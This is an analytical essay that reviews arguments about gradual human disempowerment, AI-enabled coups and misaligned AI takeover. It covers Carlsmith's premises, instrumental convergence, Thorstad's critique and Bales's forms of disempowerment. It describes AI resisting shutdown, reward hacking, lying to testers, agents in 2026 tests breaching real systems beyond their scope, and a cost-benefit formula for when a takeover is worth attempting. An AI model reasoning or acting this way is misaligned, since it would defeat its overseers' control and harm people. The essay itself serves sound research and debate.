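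Almost everyone would lose power in such a coup, including most politicians, army officers and rich people, but the leader and perhaps a few allies would gain it. In the gradual version, even presidents and chief executives end up unable to change course. A coup would still leave humans in charge of civilisation, unlike a world where AI systems make all the decisions. Sienicki and Sienicki measure human influence over civilisation on a scale from 0 to 1, and they acknowledge that it does not show how that influence is divided among people. A world with one all-powerful human could therefore score well.

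The winner of a coup might not stay in control either. A participant in an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power for them and could not easily use other people to check it. If the AI were misaligned, the plotters would have made its own takeover much easier.

Weaker AI might already help people plot a coup. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about an Anthropic model with advanced hacking skills, predicts that competitors and eventually public models will match those skills. A smaller group could then disable important infrastructure at a critical moment, though the plotters would still need people or machines to obey them afterward.

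Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to audit their systems for secret loyalties and to share their most capable systems with several parties, so that nobody has sole access. They also want governments to buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. These are sensible precautions, though sharing powerful AI more widely could let more people misuse it.

### What an intelligence explosion would change

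An intelligence explosion would leave people less time to notice gradual disempowerment and correct it. The European Union's AI Act was proposed in April 2021 and came into force 40 months later, in August 2024. If technology advanced ten times faster than it does now, about 33 years' worth of today's progress would happen in those 40 months, and 40 years' worth during a government's four-year term.

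Organisations would also gain more from cutting people out of decisions as economic growth sped up. Suppose a committee takes a month to approve each of an AI system's plans. A month's delay costs about 0.25 per cent of output in an economy that grows by 3 per cent a year, and about 6 per cent in one that doubles every year. A company might accept the smaller loss for the sake of safety, but few could accept the larger one for long if their competitors did not.

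The risk of a coup would also rise. A company six months ahead of its rivals would have a lead equivalent to five years of progress at today's pace, and outsiders might not know what its systems could do.

Speed could help people by making gradual disempowerment harder to overlook. If millions lost their jobs in the same year, they could organise while humans still controlled many of the institutions they needed. A slow decline over fifty years might never provoke such a response. However, an explosion would also leave less time to act.

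### Would people resist?

Jedlička argues that people would fight back long before they lost their influence. He raises the same objection about one-sided feedback against Kulveit and colleagues as against Kasirzadeh's scenario, and says both treat society as passive. In his view, people who lose jobs or freedom to AI would form movements, while those who depend on the AI industry would defend it, and the conflict could slow, redirect or reverse the process. He adds that Europe, China and the United States have such different institutions that they are unlikely to all reach the same outcome.

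He also thinks society could change suddenly before the technology arrives, because people expect an intelligence explosion. He calls this a *social singularity*. People who believe a prediction of disempowerment could then act to prevent it from coming true. The idea of gradual disempowerment has begun to reach a wider public, and CBS News published an article about it in October 2026.

Jedlička is right that a smooth decline is unlikely. But resistance can fail, and his own examples show how much its success depends on whether the people resisting are needed. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, faced thousands of soldiers and lost. British workers won far more later in the century, when factory owners needed them and they could strike. American screenwriters secured limits on the use of AI in 2023 because studios still needed their scripts. Resistance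 is therefore most likely to work early, before people lose that leverage.

Jedlička concedes that a failed revolt could strengthen the people in power, and that the societies which have escaped technological traps so far may have been lucky. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any upheaval. He doesn't specify when resistance would succeed, so his critique makes the outcome less certain without showing that people would win.

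### Could AI represent people?

Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that would argue for a person's interests and keep pace with an automated economy. For example, a tenant's delegate could read every planning application in the city, object to the harmful ones and bargain with the developers' delegates. Among the reasons for doubting that the problem is pressing, 80,000 Hours lists the broader hope that advanced AI could help people solve it if they avoid AI's other dangers.

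This is a serious objection, because people who lose influence gradually would have far better advisers than they have today. But good advice would not give them bargaining power. A delegate could explain to the tenant exactly how she was losing her home and still have nothing to offer the developer. A rich company could also afford a million delegates for each of hers. Delegates would help most if people used them early to agree on rules that would protect people later, while they still had votes and jobs to bargain with.

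Delegates would also have to tell people what they did not want to hear. Companies train AI partly on users' approval, and users may prefer an adviser that agrees with them.

### Would competition still favour healthy societies?

Some also hope that countries that treat people well will keep outperforming those that do not. In the twentieth century, educated and reasonably free populations produced better technology and stronger economies. Some autocracies, such as South Korea and Taiwan, became democracies after investing in education.

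Kulveit and colleagues reply that competition favours whatever works, whether or not it is good for people. Schools made countries stronger because educated people worked and fought better. If machines did the working and fighting, a country that spent a fifth of its output on its citizens would have less left for machines than a country that spent a hundredth.

The reply assumes that people contribute only labour, but free societies may also make fewer disastrous mistakes, because journalists and opposition parties expose bad policies that a dictator's staff would hide. That advantage could survive automation if AI advisers flattered rulers, but it would shrink if rulers could get honest advice from AI. Nobody knows which is more likely, so competition is a weak guarantee at best.

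### What researchers have measured

The most detailed measurements so far concern individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They define a person as disempowered in a situation if she has false beliefs about it, makes value judgements that are not really her own or acts against her values. A conversation rarely reveals someone's true values, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For example, a chatbot might confirm a user's delusion that the government is spying on him, or write every message a user sends to her partner. Losing a skill does not count by itself, since someone who navigates by satellite instead of by the stars still gets where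 she wants to go.

An AI model rated each conversation that passed a first screening. The table shows some of the results.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% (1 in 1,300) |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% (1 in 2,100) |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% (1 in 5,600) |
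| Signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in a crisis | about 0.3% (1 in 300) |

The potential for disempowerment was highest in conversations about personal matters. It was moderate or severe in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software. Severe potential to distort beliefs was rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with that potential.

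Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, but they could not determine why. The models had changed, and the people who gave ratings and how much they were willing to reveal may have changed too. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, often including regret. But users who had come to believe something false still rated the conversation highly, perhaps because they had not noticed.

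Companies use models of human preferences to train chatbots, so the researchers tested whether one such model would discourage this behaviour. When they used it to choose among a chatbot's possible answers, the share of disempowering answers changed little. This kind of training would therefore not reliably remove the problem.

The figures are rough. The rating model usually came within one level of human raters, but the scale has only four levels. The researchers also looked at each conversation separately, so they missed people who later regretted the advice but never told the chatbot.

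Sharma and colleagues' study does not measure whether institutions still need people. They suggest that if people who work with AI outcompete those who work without it, and the AI subtly replaces their judgement, a growing share of important work will express values other than the workers' own. That is plausible, but most of the worrying conversations concerned private life, and the study did not follow what happened at work.

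Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures, such as the share of major company decisions that AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and the complexity of new laws. Defining what to measure is still hard. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework even within the armed forces, where the chain of command is unusually clear. Governments could start by recording how often officials overrule an AI system's recommendation. A figure close to zero would be hard to interpret, though, because it could mean either that officials had stopped using their judgement or that the recommendations were good.

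## How misaligned AI systems could take power

An official who has stopped overruling an AI system can start again as long as the system accepts correction, but in an AI takeover the system would resist. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts this with a nuclear accident. AI systems that wanted to keep power would look for a way around every countermeasure, whereas radioactive contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread and isn't cleverer than the people trying to contain it.

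### Six premises

In a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divides the case for expecting a takeover into six premises about what might happen by 2070. Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true.

1. Possibility: people become able to build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power would do for them.
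2. Incentives: companies and governments have strong reasons to build and use such systems.
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to use.
4. Power-seeking: some of the systems in use do seek power in unintended ways and cause great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total.
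5. Disempowerment: the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe: this loss is an existential catastrophe.

The possibility premise describes a system that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. The system also makes and carries out plans, and it has a model of the world accurate enough to predict what it would gain from power over people. A chess program plans chess moves better than any human, but its model covers only the board.

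The incentives premise concerns whether anyone would use such systems despite the danger. Carlsmith imagines that scientists create chimpanzees cleverer than humans and reward them with food and entertainment for designing vaccines and business strategies. The chimpanzees don't care about helping people and would seize power if it got them more food. They are harmless in the laboratory, but people would find it hard to leave them there once a pandemic broke out or a rival politician began to win elections on their advice.

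Companies will correct obvious misbehavior in AI systems because it makes the systems useless to them. The danger comes from systems that do well in every test but seek power in some situation the tests left out. A system seeking influence would also have a reason to behave well during testing, since that would persuade people to use it.

Most misalignment has nothing to do with seeking power, so the argument that misaligned AI systems could take power needs a separate premise that they would seek it. For example, a system that runs an electricity grid might have a flaw that makes it supply only one of two towns during storms. The other town could suffer badly, but engineers could disconnect the system. The system would be far more dangerous if it sought power, such as by breaking into other computers to improve its calculations or stopping the engineers from disconnecting it.

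Even then, Carlsmith thinks people may well succeed in correcting such systems, so he treats disempowerment as a further step. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) gives three reasons people might fail. AI systems could be far better than people at the tasks that bring power. They could also be extremely numerous, because software is easy to copy. And people might hand over power voluntarily, for example by letting AI control military drones.

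The catastrophe premise is a value judgement rather than a forecast. Carlsmith put the probability of the whole scenario at about 5 per cent in 2021 and at more than 10 per cent a year later.

In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung (2024) argues from four premises that humanity will be disempowered. The first is that by 2100, people will be able to build AI capable of disempowering humanity. The second is that if they can build it, they will, because of incentives and failures to coordinate. The third is that some of it will be misaligned, because alignment seems hard and many groups may build powerful AI. The fourth is that misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity, because doing so is useful for a large range of misaligned goals.

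Dung's shorter argument has no separate step in which an AI's attempt to disempower humanity might fail, so "capable of disempowering humanity" has to mean that the AI would succeed if it tried, against whatever defences people had by then. This makes Dung's premise about what people can build much harder to establish than Carlsmith's, which requires only a system that is good at some powerful tasks.

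### Power as a means

Both arguments rely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful. Bales and colleagues give the example of an AI system whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems. Money would let it hire research assistants or pay for more computing power. It would prove fewer theorems if someone switched it off or changed its goal, so it also has a reason to prevent both. The thesis has exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to do nothing.

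Carlsmith describes an experiment in which something similar happened on a small scale. OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks, and the seekers learned to get in with a ramp. The hiders then learned to lock the ramp away before the seekers could reach it. Neither team was rewarded for controlling objects, but doing so helped both to win. But the game was very simple, and the researchers did not try to discourage the agents from taking things.

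A common objection is that intelligent people mostly don't try to take over the world. Carlsmith replies that this depends partly on how hard power is to get. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. People also have moral objections to many ways of gaining power and live among others who are about as capable as they are, whereas a superintelligent system might face neither restraint.

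### Where the wrong goals could come from

The theorem-proving system would be safe if it also cared enough about people. It might not, because training can misalign a system in two ways.

*Reward misspecification* means that designers reward the wrong thing. In one well-known case, designers wanted an AI system to win a boat race in a video game but rewarded it for points, and it learned to steer in circles and collect the same points over and over. In another, people rated how well a simulated hand grasped an object, and the system learned to place the hand where it only appeared to grasp the object.

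*Goal misgeneralisation* can happen even when designers reward the right thing. Bales and colleagues describe a system that learned to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters. It also learned to collect shields, which helped it survive the monsters, and it kept collecting shields in places where there were no monsters. In an older simulation, trees hid agents from predators, and the agents evolved such a strong attraction to the trees that they starved rather than leave.

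These failures are easy to spot and usually easy to repair. They are more worrying when people cannot fully check a system's work, because people then reward what looks good to them. But a system that hoards shields is very different from one that disempowers humanity, and much of the dispute is about how the first kind of failure could lead to the second.

### Thorstad's three claims

The philosopher David Thorstad, who also doubts that AI progress will keep accelerating, argues that nobody has shown how. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often treat as one:

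- *Goal realisation*: power would help an agent to achieve a wide range of goals.
- *Goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently and catastrophically disempowered.

Goal realisation is easy to accept, but it doesn't imply goal pursuit, because agents usually have several goals. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and the welfare of others.

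Goal pursuit doesn't imply catastrophic goal pursuit either. Nearly everyone wants to be paid, far fewer people would rob a bank, and almost nobody seeks permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks most people would find ruling the world unappealing, so expecting to fail isn't their only reason for not trying. In his view, only catastrophic goal pursuit is strong enough to support the conclusion that AI will disempower humanity, and the usual arguments establish at most the weaker claims.

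Misalignment alone does not make an AI system dangerous. A system that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned but not a threat. To be dangerous, a system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or want something else so much that it would disempower people to get it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible. Within weeks, it gives every living person tumours so that it can test its drugs on them.

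Thorstad replies that Russell's story assumes a system that follows instructions absurdly literally, whereas language models understand what people mean. He put the scenario to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he admits is far from the best. It listed sensible research strategies, refused to infect anyone and explained that the purpose was to save lives. When he described a game that gives points for opening chests, it recognised that collecting keys and ignoring the chests would be a mistake, although a much simpler AI system had learned to do this. He expects goal misgeneralisation to become rarer as training covers more of the world.

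His distinction between the claims is valuable, because some versions of the argument move from the weakest to the strongest without comment. Dung's version does this, at least in outline, when it infers from the usefulness of disempowering humanity that AI will try to do it. But catastrophic goal pursuit is a stronger claim than Carlsmith's premises require. It concerns a wide range of agents, while Carlsmith needs only some of the systems in use to seek power. If one design in fifty had dangerous goals, such goals would not be typical, but a company might still run millions of copies of that design.

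Carlsmith also allows for cases where AI systems disempower humanity only through their combined power-seeking. Several systems might each take control of a different network or army for its own purposes, and together they could leave people with no power even though none had set out to rule the world. Thorstad could fairly reply that someone still has to explain why even a few systems would seize that kind of control.

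### A theorem about staying switched on

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to strengthen the case for instrumental convergence with a mathematical proof. Thorstad focuses his criticism on this proof because most later proofs build on it.

Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room with two places, A and B, and stay in whichever it prefers. Its designers assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 points to shutdown, A and B in any order, which gives six possible assignments. If the agent cares only about where it ends up, shutting down is best in the two assignments that give shutdown 3 points, and staying on is best in the other four. If the room had 99 places, staying on would be best in 99 per cent of assignments.

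The theorem generalises this to any case where the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one. Whatever rewards one starts with, at least as many ways of shuffling them favour the choice that leaves more options as favour the choice that leaves fewer. Turner and colleagues call an agent powerful to the extent that it is well placed to achieve whatever goals it might have. Shutdown leaves only one option, so for most reward schemes it means giving up power.

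Thorstad accepts the proof but denies that it shows much about takeovers. The proof concerns shutdown, and an agent that resists being switched off may have no further ambitions. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued that disempowering humanity might even reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer other agents to deal with. An agent could also use power, in Turner's sense, to save whales or help people.

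Thorstad also shows that one can easily use the theorem to reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose engineers replace shutdown with a region he calls Dreamland. An agent that goes there can never leave, but it can move freely between many harmless activities, such as counting different flocks of sheep. If Dreamland has ten places, then A and B bring the total to twelve, and the best place is in Dreamland in 10 of every 12 cases, or 83 per cent. By the same reasoning that led to the worry about shutdown, most agents would go to Dreamland.

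A clever agent would probably see that the flocks are all much alike and treat Dreamland as a kind of shutdown. But then the number of options doesn't reliably predict what the agent will do, which also undermines the original worry. If the number does reliably predict it, engineers have an easy way to make agents harmless.

Thorstad's last and strongest objection is that counting reward schemes cannot show how likely a dangerous one is, because training doesn't assign values at random. He could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and most ways of shuffling the values he places on these four outcomes would favour a crime. That doesn't mean he was lucky to turn out law-abiding, because upbringing doesn't assign values at random either.

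This seems right. The theorem still supports a more modest conclusion, that designers should not expect a system to accept being switched off unless they train it to. It does not address whether that training would work. Bales and colleagues report a similar point from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who notes that safety depends on the goals future systems will actually have, which may not be typical of all possible goals.

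### Yudkowsky and Soares on what training leaves behind

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do make a claim about training in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In a review, Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, sums up their core argument in roughly four steps:

1. Current methods produce AI systems with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn rewards in training.
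2. What such a system would want most is a world that people would consider worthless.
3. A superintelligent system could take over the world and get what it wants.
4. Therefore, if people build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, it will take over and create such a world.

Yudkowsky and Soares often compare training to natural selection, which favoured people who passed on their genes. The people it produced care about food, sex and status rather than their genes, and many use contraception when it is available. In the same way, a company that rewards helpful behaviour might get a system with some other goal that led it to act helpfully in training. The difference might not show until the system had options that nobody had tested.

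This answers Thorstad better than any theorem, because it explains why dangerous goals might be common without assuming that training assigns goals at random. It also weakens his evidence from GPT-4o, because a chatbot that gives the right moral answer has shown only that it can identify what people think is right. Carlsmith made the same point in 2021 when he argued that AI systems will need to understand what people want in order to be useful, and that the hard part is giving them the same goals.

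In the dialogue *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, Yudkowsky rejects the hope that AI systems will come to accept the moral rules they learn, as most children do. He expects everything that works in children to go wrong at once in AI, along with several other things. He thinks that even if three of these things went exactly as they do in children, that would not be enough to save humanity.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a system with truly general intelligence would reflect on its goals and revise those that made no rational or ethical sense. Bales and colleagues answer that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without examining their goals in this way.

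Carlsmith agrees that AI motives may be strange, but thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are too pessimistic about what follows. Natural selection could not make people care about their genes directly, because nobody had the concept of a gene until recently. Language models, however, learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, from human writing, so training can build on them. He also complains that people who worry about alignment count every case of bad behaviour as evidence but ignore the many cases of models behaving well in unfamiliar situations.

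His main reply is that an AI system can be safe without sharing people's goals. An AI's goals would have to be almost exactly right if it were to rule the universe, but one meant to follow instructions needs to refuse certain actions, such as deceiving its users or copying itself without permission. It might refuse them reliably for odd reasons. Similarly, image-recognition systems make mistakes that no human would make, yet many are reliable enough to use.

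This lowers the standard that training has to meet, but Carlsmith acknowledges that an AI with a long-term goal and a firm rule against lying may still find a plan that is just as harmful and involves no lies. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on strange motives to restrain systems more intelligent than people, and wants to use such systems only briefly, to help find something better. Carlsmith was about to join Anthropic when he published the essay, and wrote that he was speaking only for himself.

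### When a takeover would be worth attempting

In an earlier essay from February 2025, Carlsmith concedes that he had described instrumental convergence too vaguely. A system that has some reason to seek power may have stronger reasons not to. He compares such a system to an employee who could steal $10 million from her company. Her decision depends on how happy she is in her job, how much she wants the money, how much she objects to lying and stealing, how likely she is to succeed and how much she fears being caught.

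A simple formula captures the comparison. Let *p* be the chance of success, *A* the value of the power to the system, *I* its dislike of what it would have to do to get it, *F* its dislike of failing and *S* the value of carrying on as normal. A takeover is worth attempting if

*p* × (*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*) × *F* > *S*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *A* is 100, *F* is 200 and *S* is 40.

| Chance of success | Dislike of the steps involved | Value of attempting a takeover | Value of carrying on |
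|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | −65 | 40 |
| 90% | 30 | 43 | 40 |
| 99% | 30 | 67 | 40 |
| 99% | 70 | 28 | 40 |
| 99% | 10 | 87 | 40 |

The system does not try to take over when its chance of success is 50 per cent, but with the same goals it is just willing to try at 90 per cent. A strong enough aversion to the method can stop it even when success is almost certain, as in the fourth row. But a system with many ways to take over could look for one it is less averse to, as in the last row.

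Carlsmith thinks this is why the classic arguments imagined a system so far ahead of everyone else that it could take over easily and in many ways. Such a system can ignore the risk of failure and choose a method that most of its scruples don't rule out. To have reason to take over, it then only needs to prefer the resulting world to the best alternative, which is a much weaker condition than a strong desire to rule.

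This is the best answer to Thorstad's point about catastrophic goal pursuit, but it is only a partial one. A system that objects to lying can choose a takeover plan without lies, but one that objects to disempowering people has no such option, because every successful takeover disempowers people. If training reliably produced that second objection, the system would place little value on the power itself, and no advantage in capability would make a takeover attractive.

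Carlsmith's argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion, but a fast one would make it more likely that a single system gained such a lead, which he calls "disturbingly plausible". He stresses that by the time the first superintelligent system arrived, slightly weaker AI systems would already be improving computer security and watching for misbehaviour, and rival companies' systems might be close behind. People would then depend on those systems not to join the takeover or begin their own.

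An intelligence explosion would also leave less time to learn from warning signs. Suppose a company needs three months to find out why a system lied to its testers. With a new generation each year, the company can use what it learns in the next one, but with a new generation every two weeks, six more will be in use before it finds out. The fix may also be superficial, because punishing a system for lying may only teach it to avoid the lies that people detect. More capable systems are better at predicting what people will detect, so warning signs could become rarer even if the problem remained.

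The third difficulty arises when AI systems build their successors. A well-behaved system could get its successor's goals wrong by mistake, as human engineers can, and a misaligned one would have a reason to pass on its own goals. The legal scholar Peter Salib makes a somewhat reassuring argument that a system may see self-improvement as a risk to its own goals if it cannot control what its improved successor will want, much like Good's "selfish" machine that might not want to design its replacement. But a system that could align its successor with its own goals would lose this reason for caution, and people might not be able to tell whose goals it had passed on.

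### What AI agents did in 2026

Thorstad published his critique in June 2026, but he tested GPT-4o, which was then two years old, and looked only at what it said. Companies now use AI agents that work for hours with access to computers. What a model says it would do in an imaginary laboratory is weak evidence about what an agent will do when stuck on a real task.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. According to an Anadolu Agency report that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly.

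AI systems have exceeded their assigned scope in controlled tests. According to a September report in The Next Web, the UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, with some of its safeguards switched off. In a simulation, the model sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment, more often than an earlier OpenAI model did. That month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

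These findings support the concern about control, because agents crossed their makers' intended limits without being asked to. The findings also suggest that Thorstad was too optimistic in expecting better understanding to keep models within bounds, since these models understand instructions far better than GPT-4o did. However, the agents in the real incidents were taking hacking tests, so they were already looking for systems to break into and might have behaved better in other work.

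METR, which investigated the July attack, judged that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's scoring worked. The findings do not show a drive for power over humanity. In Thorstad's terms, this is goal pursuit, because the agents sought access as a means to something else. It is not catastrophic goal pursuit, since an agent that wants to know how a test is scored has no use for control over people once it has found out. The case also fits Carlsmith's 2025 observation that models mostly misbehaved to complete a task or for other recognisable reasons, and not yet in pursuit of strange long-term goals.

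A misaligned AI system might hide its goals, so the fact that nobody has observed such goals is only modestly reassuring. It may be more reassuring that most tasks given to AI agents are short. As Carlsmith points out, an agent with ten minutes to finish a piece of code has no time to acquire power and use it, even if more computers would help. That protection will weaken if companies give agents longer tasks, such as growing a business over five years.

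## What people would lose, and whether it would be a catastrophe

An AI agent told to grow a business for five years could end up owning mines, data centres and a bank. If it did so by finding new ore, building on waste land and offering borrowers better terms than its rivals, it would have a great deal of power, but nobody would necessarily have less of it than before. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, observes that writers on AI takeover mostly try to show that AI systems might gain power, and say much less about why this would cause people to lose theirs.

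### Power to act and power over others

A quick way to fill the gap is to claim that power always comes at somebody's expense, so if AI systems gain it, people will probably lose it. Bales replies that "power" here can mean either *power-to*, the capacity to do a broad range of things, or *power-over*, which is roughly the ability to make other people do things they would not otherwise do.

One person can gain power-to without anyone else losing power. A scientist who discovers a cure for cancer may become rich and able to do much more than before, and the patients who would have died can also do more. Power-over is always held over someone, but even that person may not be worse off. A good basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where, but the players have agreed to this and it helps their careers. They lose power only if the control is illegitimate, for example because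 the coach can ignore their interests.

Instrumental convergence supports only the claim that AI systems would seek power-to. Money, computers and energy are useful for many goals because of what their owner can do with them. To conclude that people would lose power, one has to assume either that AI systems would also seek control over people, or that they would gain or use their power-to in ways that harmed people.

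Bales divides the possible loss into three forms. He assumes throughout that AI systems pursue goals, gain a great deal of power and have no concern for human flourishing.

| Form | What people lose | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | Freedom from illegitimate control | AI systems have something to gain from controlling people, and force works better than trade |
| Incapacitation | The means to live a flourishing life | Some AI systems want resources almost without limit and can take what people need |
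| Disenfranchisement | Influence over where civilisation goes | Some AI systems have goals so large that they want to direct civilisation or use most of its resources |

### When AI systems would control people

An AI system might seek control over people because they can work for it, or because they can get in its way by shutting it down or building a competitor. But a weak system could not control anyone, and a very capable one would do the work better itself, while people would pose little threat to it. Bales calls the range between these two levels of capability the "Goldilocks zone" and leaves open whether it exists, since any system able to control humanity might already have no need to.

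An intelligence explosion makes such a zone more likely, because software could advance much faster than robotics. AI that planned better than any government might still need human workers, for decades if Lee is right and perhaps for less than ten years if Cotra is. Bales notes that a system might stop controlling people once it had passed through the zone, especially if its goals were modest. But it would also have lost one of its reasons to keep them from harm.

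Even inside the zone, force may be a poor way to get people's labour. Wars are expensive even for the winner, which is one reason countries often trade for what they want. People under attack could also fight back with any AI systems they still controlled, or ally with the attacker's rivals. An AI system might therefore do better by paying wages. Whether this would be domination depends on what makes power illegitimate. One view is that power over people must be used with the aim of benefiting them, which would rule out an employer with no concern for its workers, while another requires only that they benefit.

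Trade can be a means of control. Bales mentions critics who make this complaint about China's Belt and Road loans and about the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. But anyone who argues that people would lose power through trade has to explain which terms they would accept and why they could not refuse them, which is harder than explaining how an army could take power by force.

The philosopher Philip Pettit defines domination much more broadly. On his account, a slave whose kindly master never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could give one at any time. By that standard, AI systems would dominate people as soon as they could control them at will, even if they never did so and had no need for human labour. Bales thinks domination in this sense would be likely if AI systems ran the armies and the economy, though systems that cared about people might prevent it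 by building institutions to restrain the others.

### When people would lose their livelihoods or their influence

AI systems can incapacitate people without controlling them. For example, people can lose their food supply if a solar farm takes over the land that feeds them, even if the farm's owner never gives them orders. This can happen whether or not the people are useful or threatening, so it does not depend on whether a Goldilocks zone exists.

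The outcome depends mostly on how broad the AI systems' goals are. Bales contrasts two goals for a system that trades shares. A *narrowly scoped* goal would be to advise, within the next minute, on whether to make a particular trade. A *broadly scoped* goal would be to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. A system with the first goal needs very little, but one with the second could always use more land and energy, and might treat even slight interference from people as a threat worth suppressing.

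Broadly scoped goals also make disenfranchisement more likely, because a system that wants to shape the distant future has a reason to direct civilisation towards its aim, while a system with a small task usually doesn't. Bales mentions one exception, in which seizing control is so easy that many systems with small goals might sign a binding agreement to take over together and then use their power for each member's purposes. The systems would have to be able to overpower humanity easily and trust one another to keep the agreement.

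As Bales says, it is an open question whether companies will build systems with broadly scoped goals, since even a system that works on one task for years may have a goal that eventually ends.

### Whether radical disempowerment needs extremely powerful AI

Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely powerful AI, and that the arguments for expecting AI to become so powerful are speculative. He thinks the case for human disempowerment is fairly strong if Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's assumptions about AI are right, but much weaker if they are not.

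This seems right for a takeover. To deprive people everywhere of food and shelter, AI systems would have to take almost everything people live on, while governments and any AI systems still on the human side resisted. A system that was merely better than people at business or hacking could do great damage without coming close to this.

The conclusion is less secure for disenfranchisement. Gradual disempowerment requires only that AI be good enough at ordinary work for people to prefer its judgement to their own, so it could happen without AI defeating anyone. Bales mentions this possibility at the start of his paper but sets it aside to concentrate on takeovers.

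Systems with modest goals can also collectively behave as if they had a large one. Bales compares them to locusts, each of which eats very little while the swarm strips a field bare. A thousand companies might each use AI whose only goal is to meet next quarter's sales target, and together they could still take more land every year. He says a proper analysis of such interactions would need its own paper.

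By expanding into space, AI systems could gain nearly all resources without taking any from people. If people kept all the sunlight that reaches the Earth and machines used the rest, people would have less than a billionth of the Sun's energy and almost no say in what most of civilisation did. This would require extraordinary engineering, but machines would not have to overcome human resistance by being better at war or persuasion.

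### A comfortable society without a say

Suppose in 2080 every household has an income worth $200,000 in today's money and nobody has to work. People publish what they like, worship as they please, travel anywhere on Earth and elect their town councils. AI systems make all the larger decisions, such as how fast to build in space, what kinds of new minds to create and which laws those minds live under. The AI systems reply politely to letters from humans but take no instructions from them.

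These people have more of the means to live well than almost anyone alive today, but they have lost nearly all influence over the course of civilisation. Whether they also live under domination in Pettit's sense depends on whether the AI systems could stop the payments tomorrow.

Bales describes a similar case in which humanity keeps the Earth and AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. The AI systems might leave people the Earth out of slight concern for them, or because people had weapons that could survive a first strike and do enough damage in return to make the planet not worth taking. Some would deny that people in this position had lost power, since they could still run a flourishing society. Bales leaves open whether to call this disempowerment, because he thinks that choice depends partly on how bad the arrangement is.

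Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, gave one reason to think disempowerment isn't very bad. In an interview with Patel, he pointed out that most people already have little influence over who controls nuclear weapons or how their own country behaves. By this reasoning, a single voter among billions would hardly notice losing a say in the settlement of the galaxy.

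This is true of each person separately, but voters together do remove governments. Today's rulers are also human, so they need the same air and food as everyone else. AI systems would need neither. Bales similarly argues that disenfranchisement would remove a protection against extinction, because people who care whether humanity survives now make many of the important decisions. The comfortable society might last for ever, but its members would depend on the AI systems continuing to maintain it.

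The judgement may also depend on when one makes it. Once AI systems with moral claims of their own outnumbered people, it might be just for them to have most of the say. But as Bales points out, that would not mean people should want to create this situation.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Carlsmith's last premise is that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. This is far from obvious if the disempowered society is comfortable. Even whether human extinction would qualify depends on how one defines "existential catastrophe".

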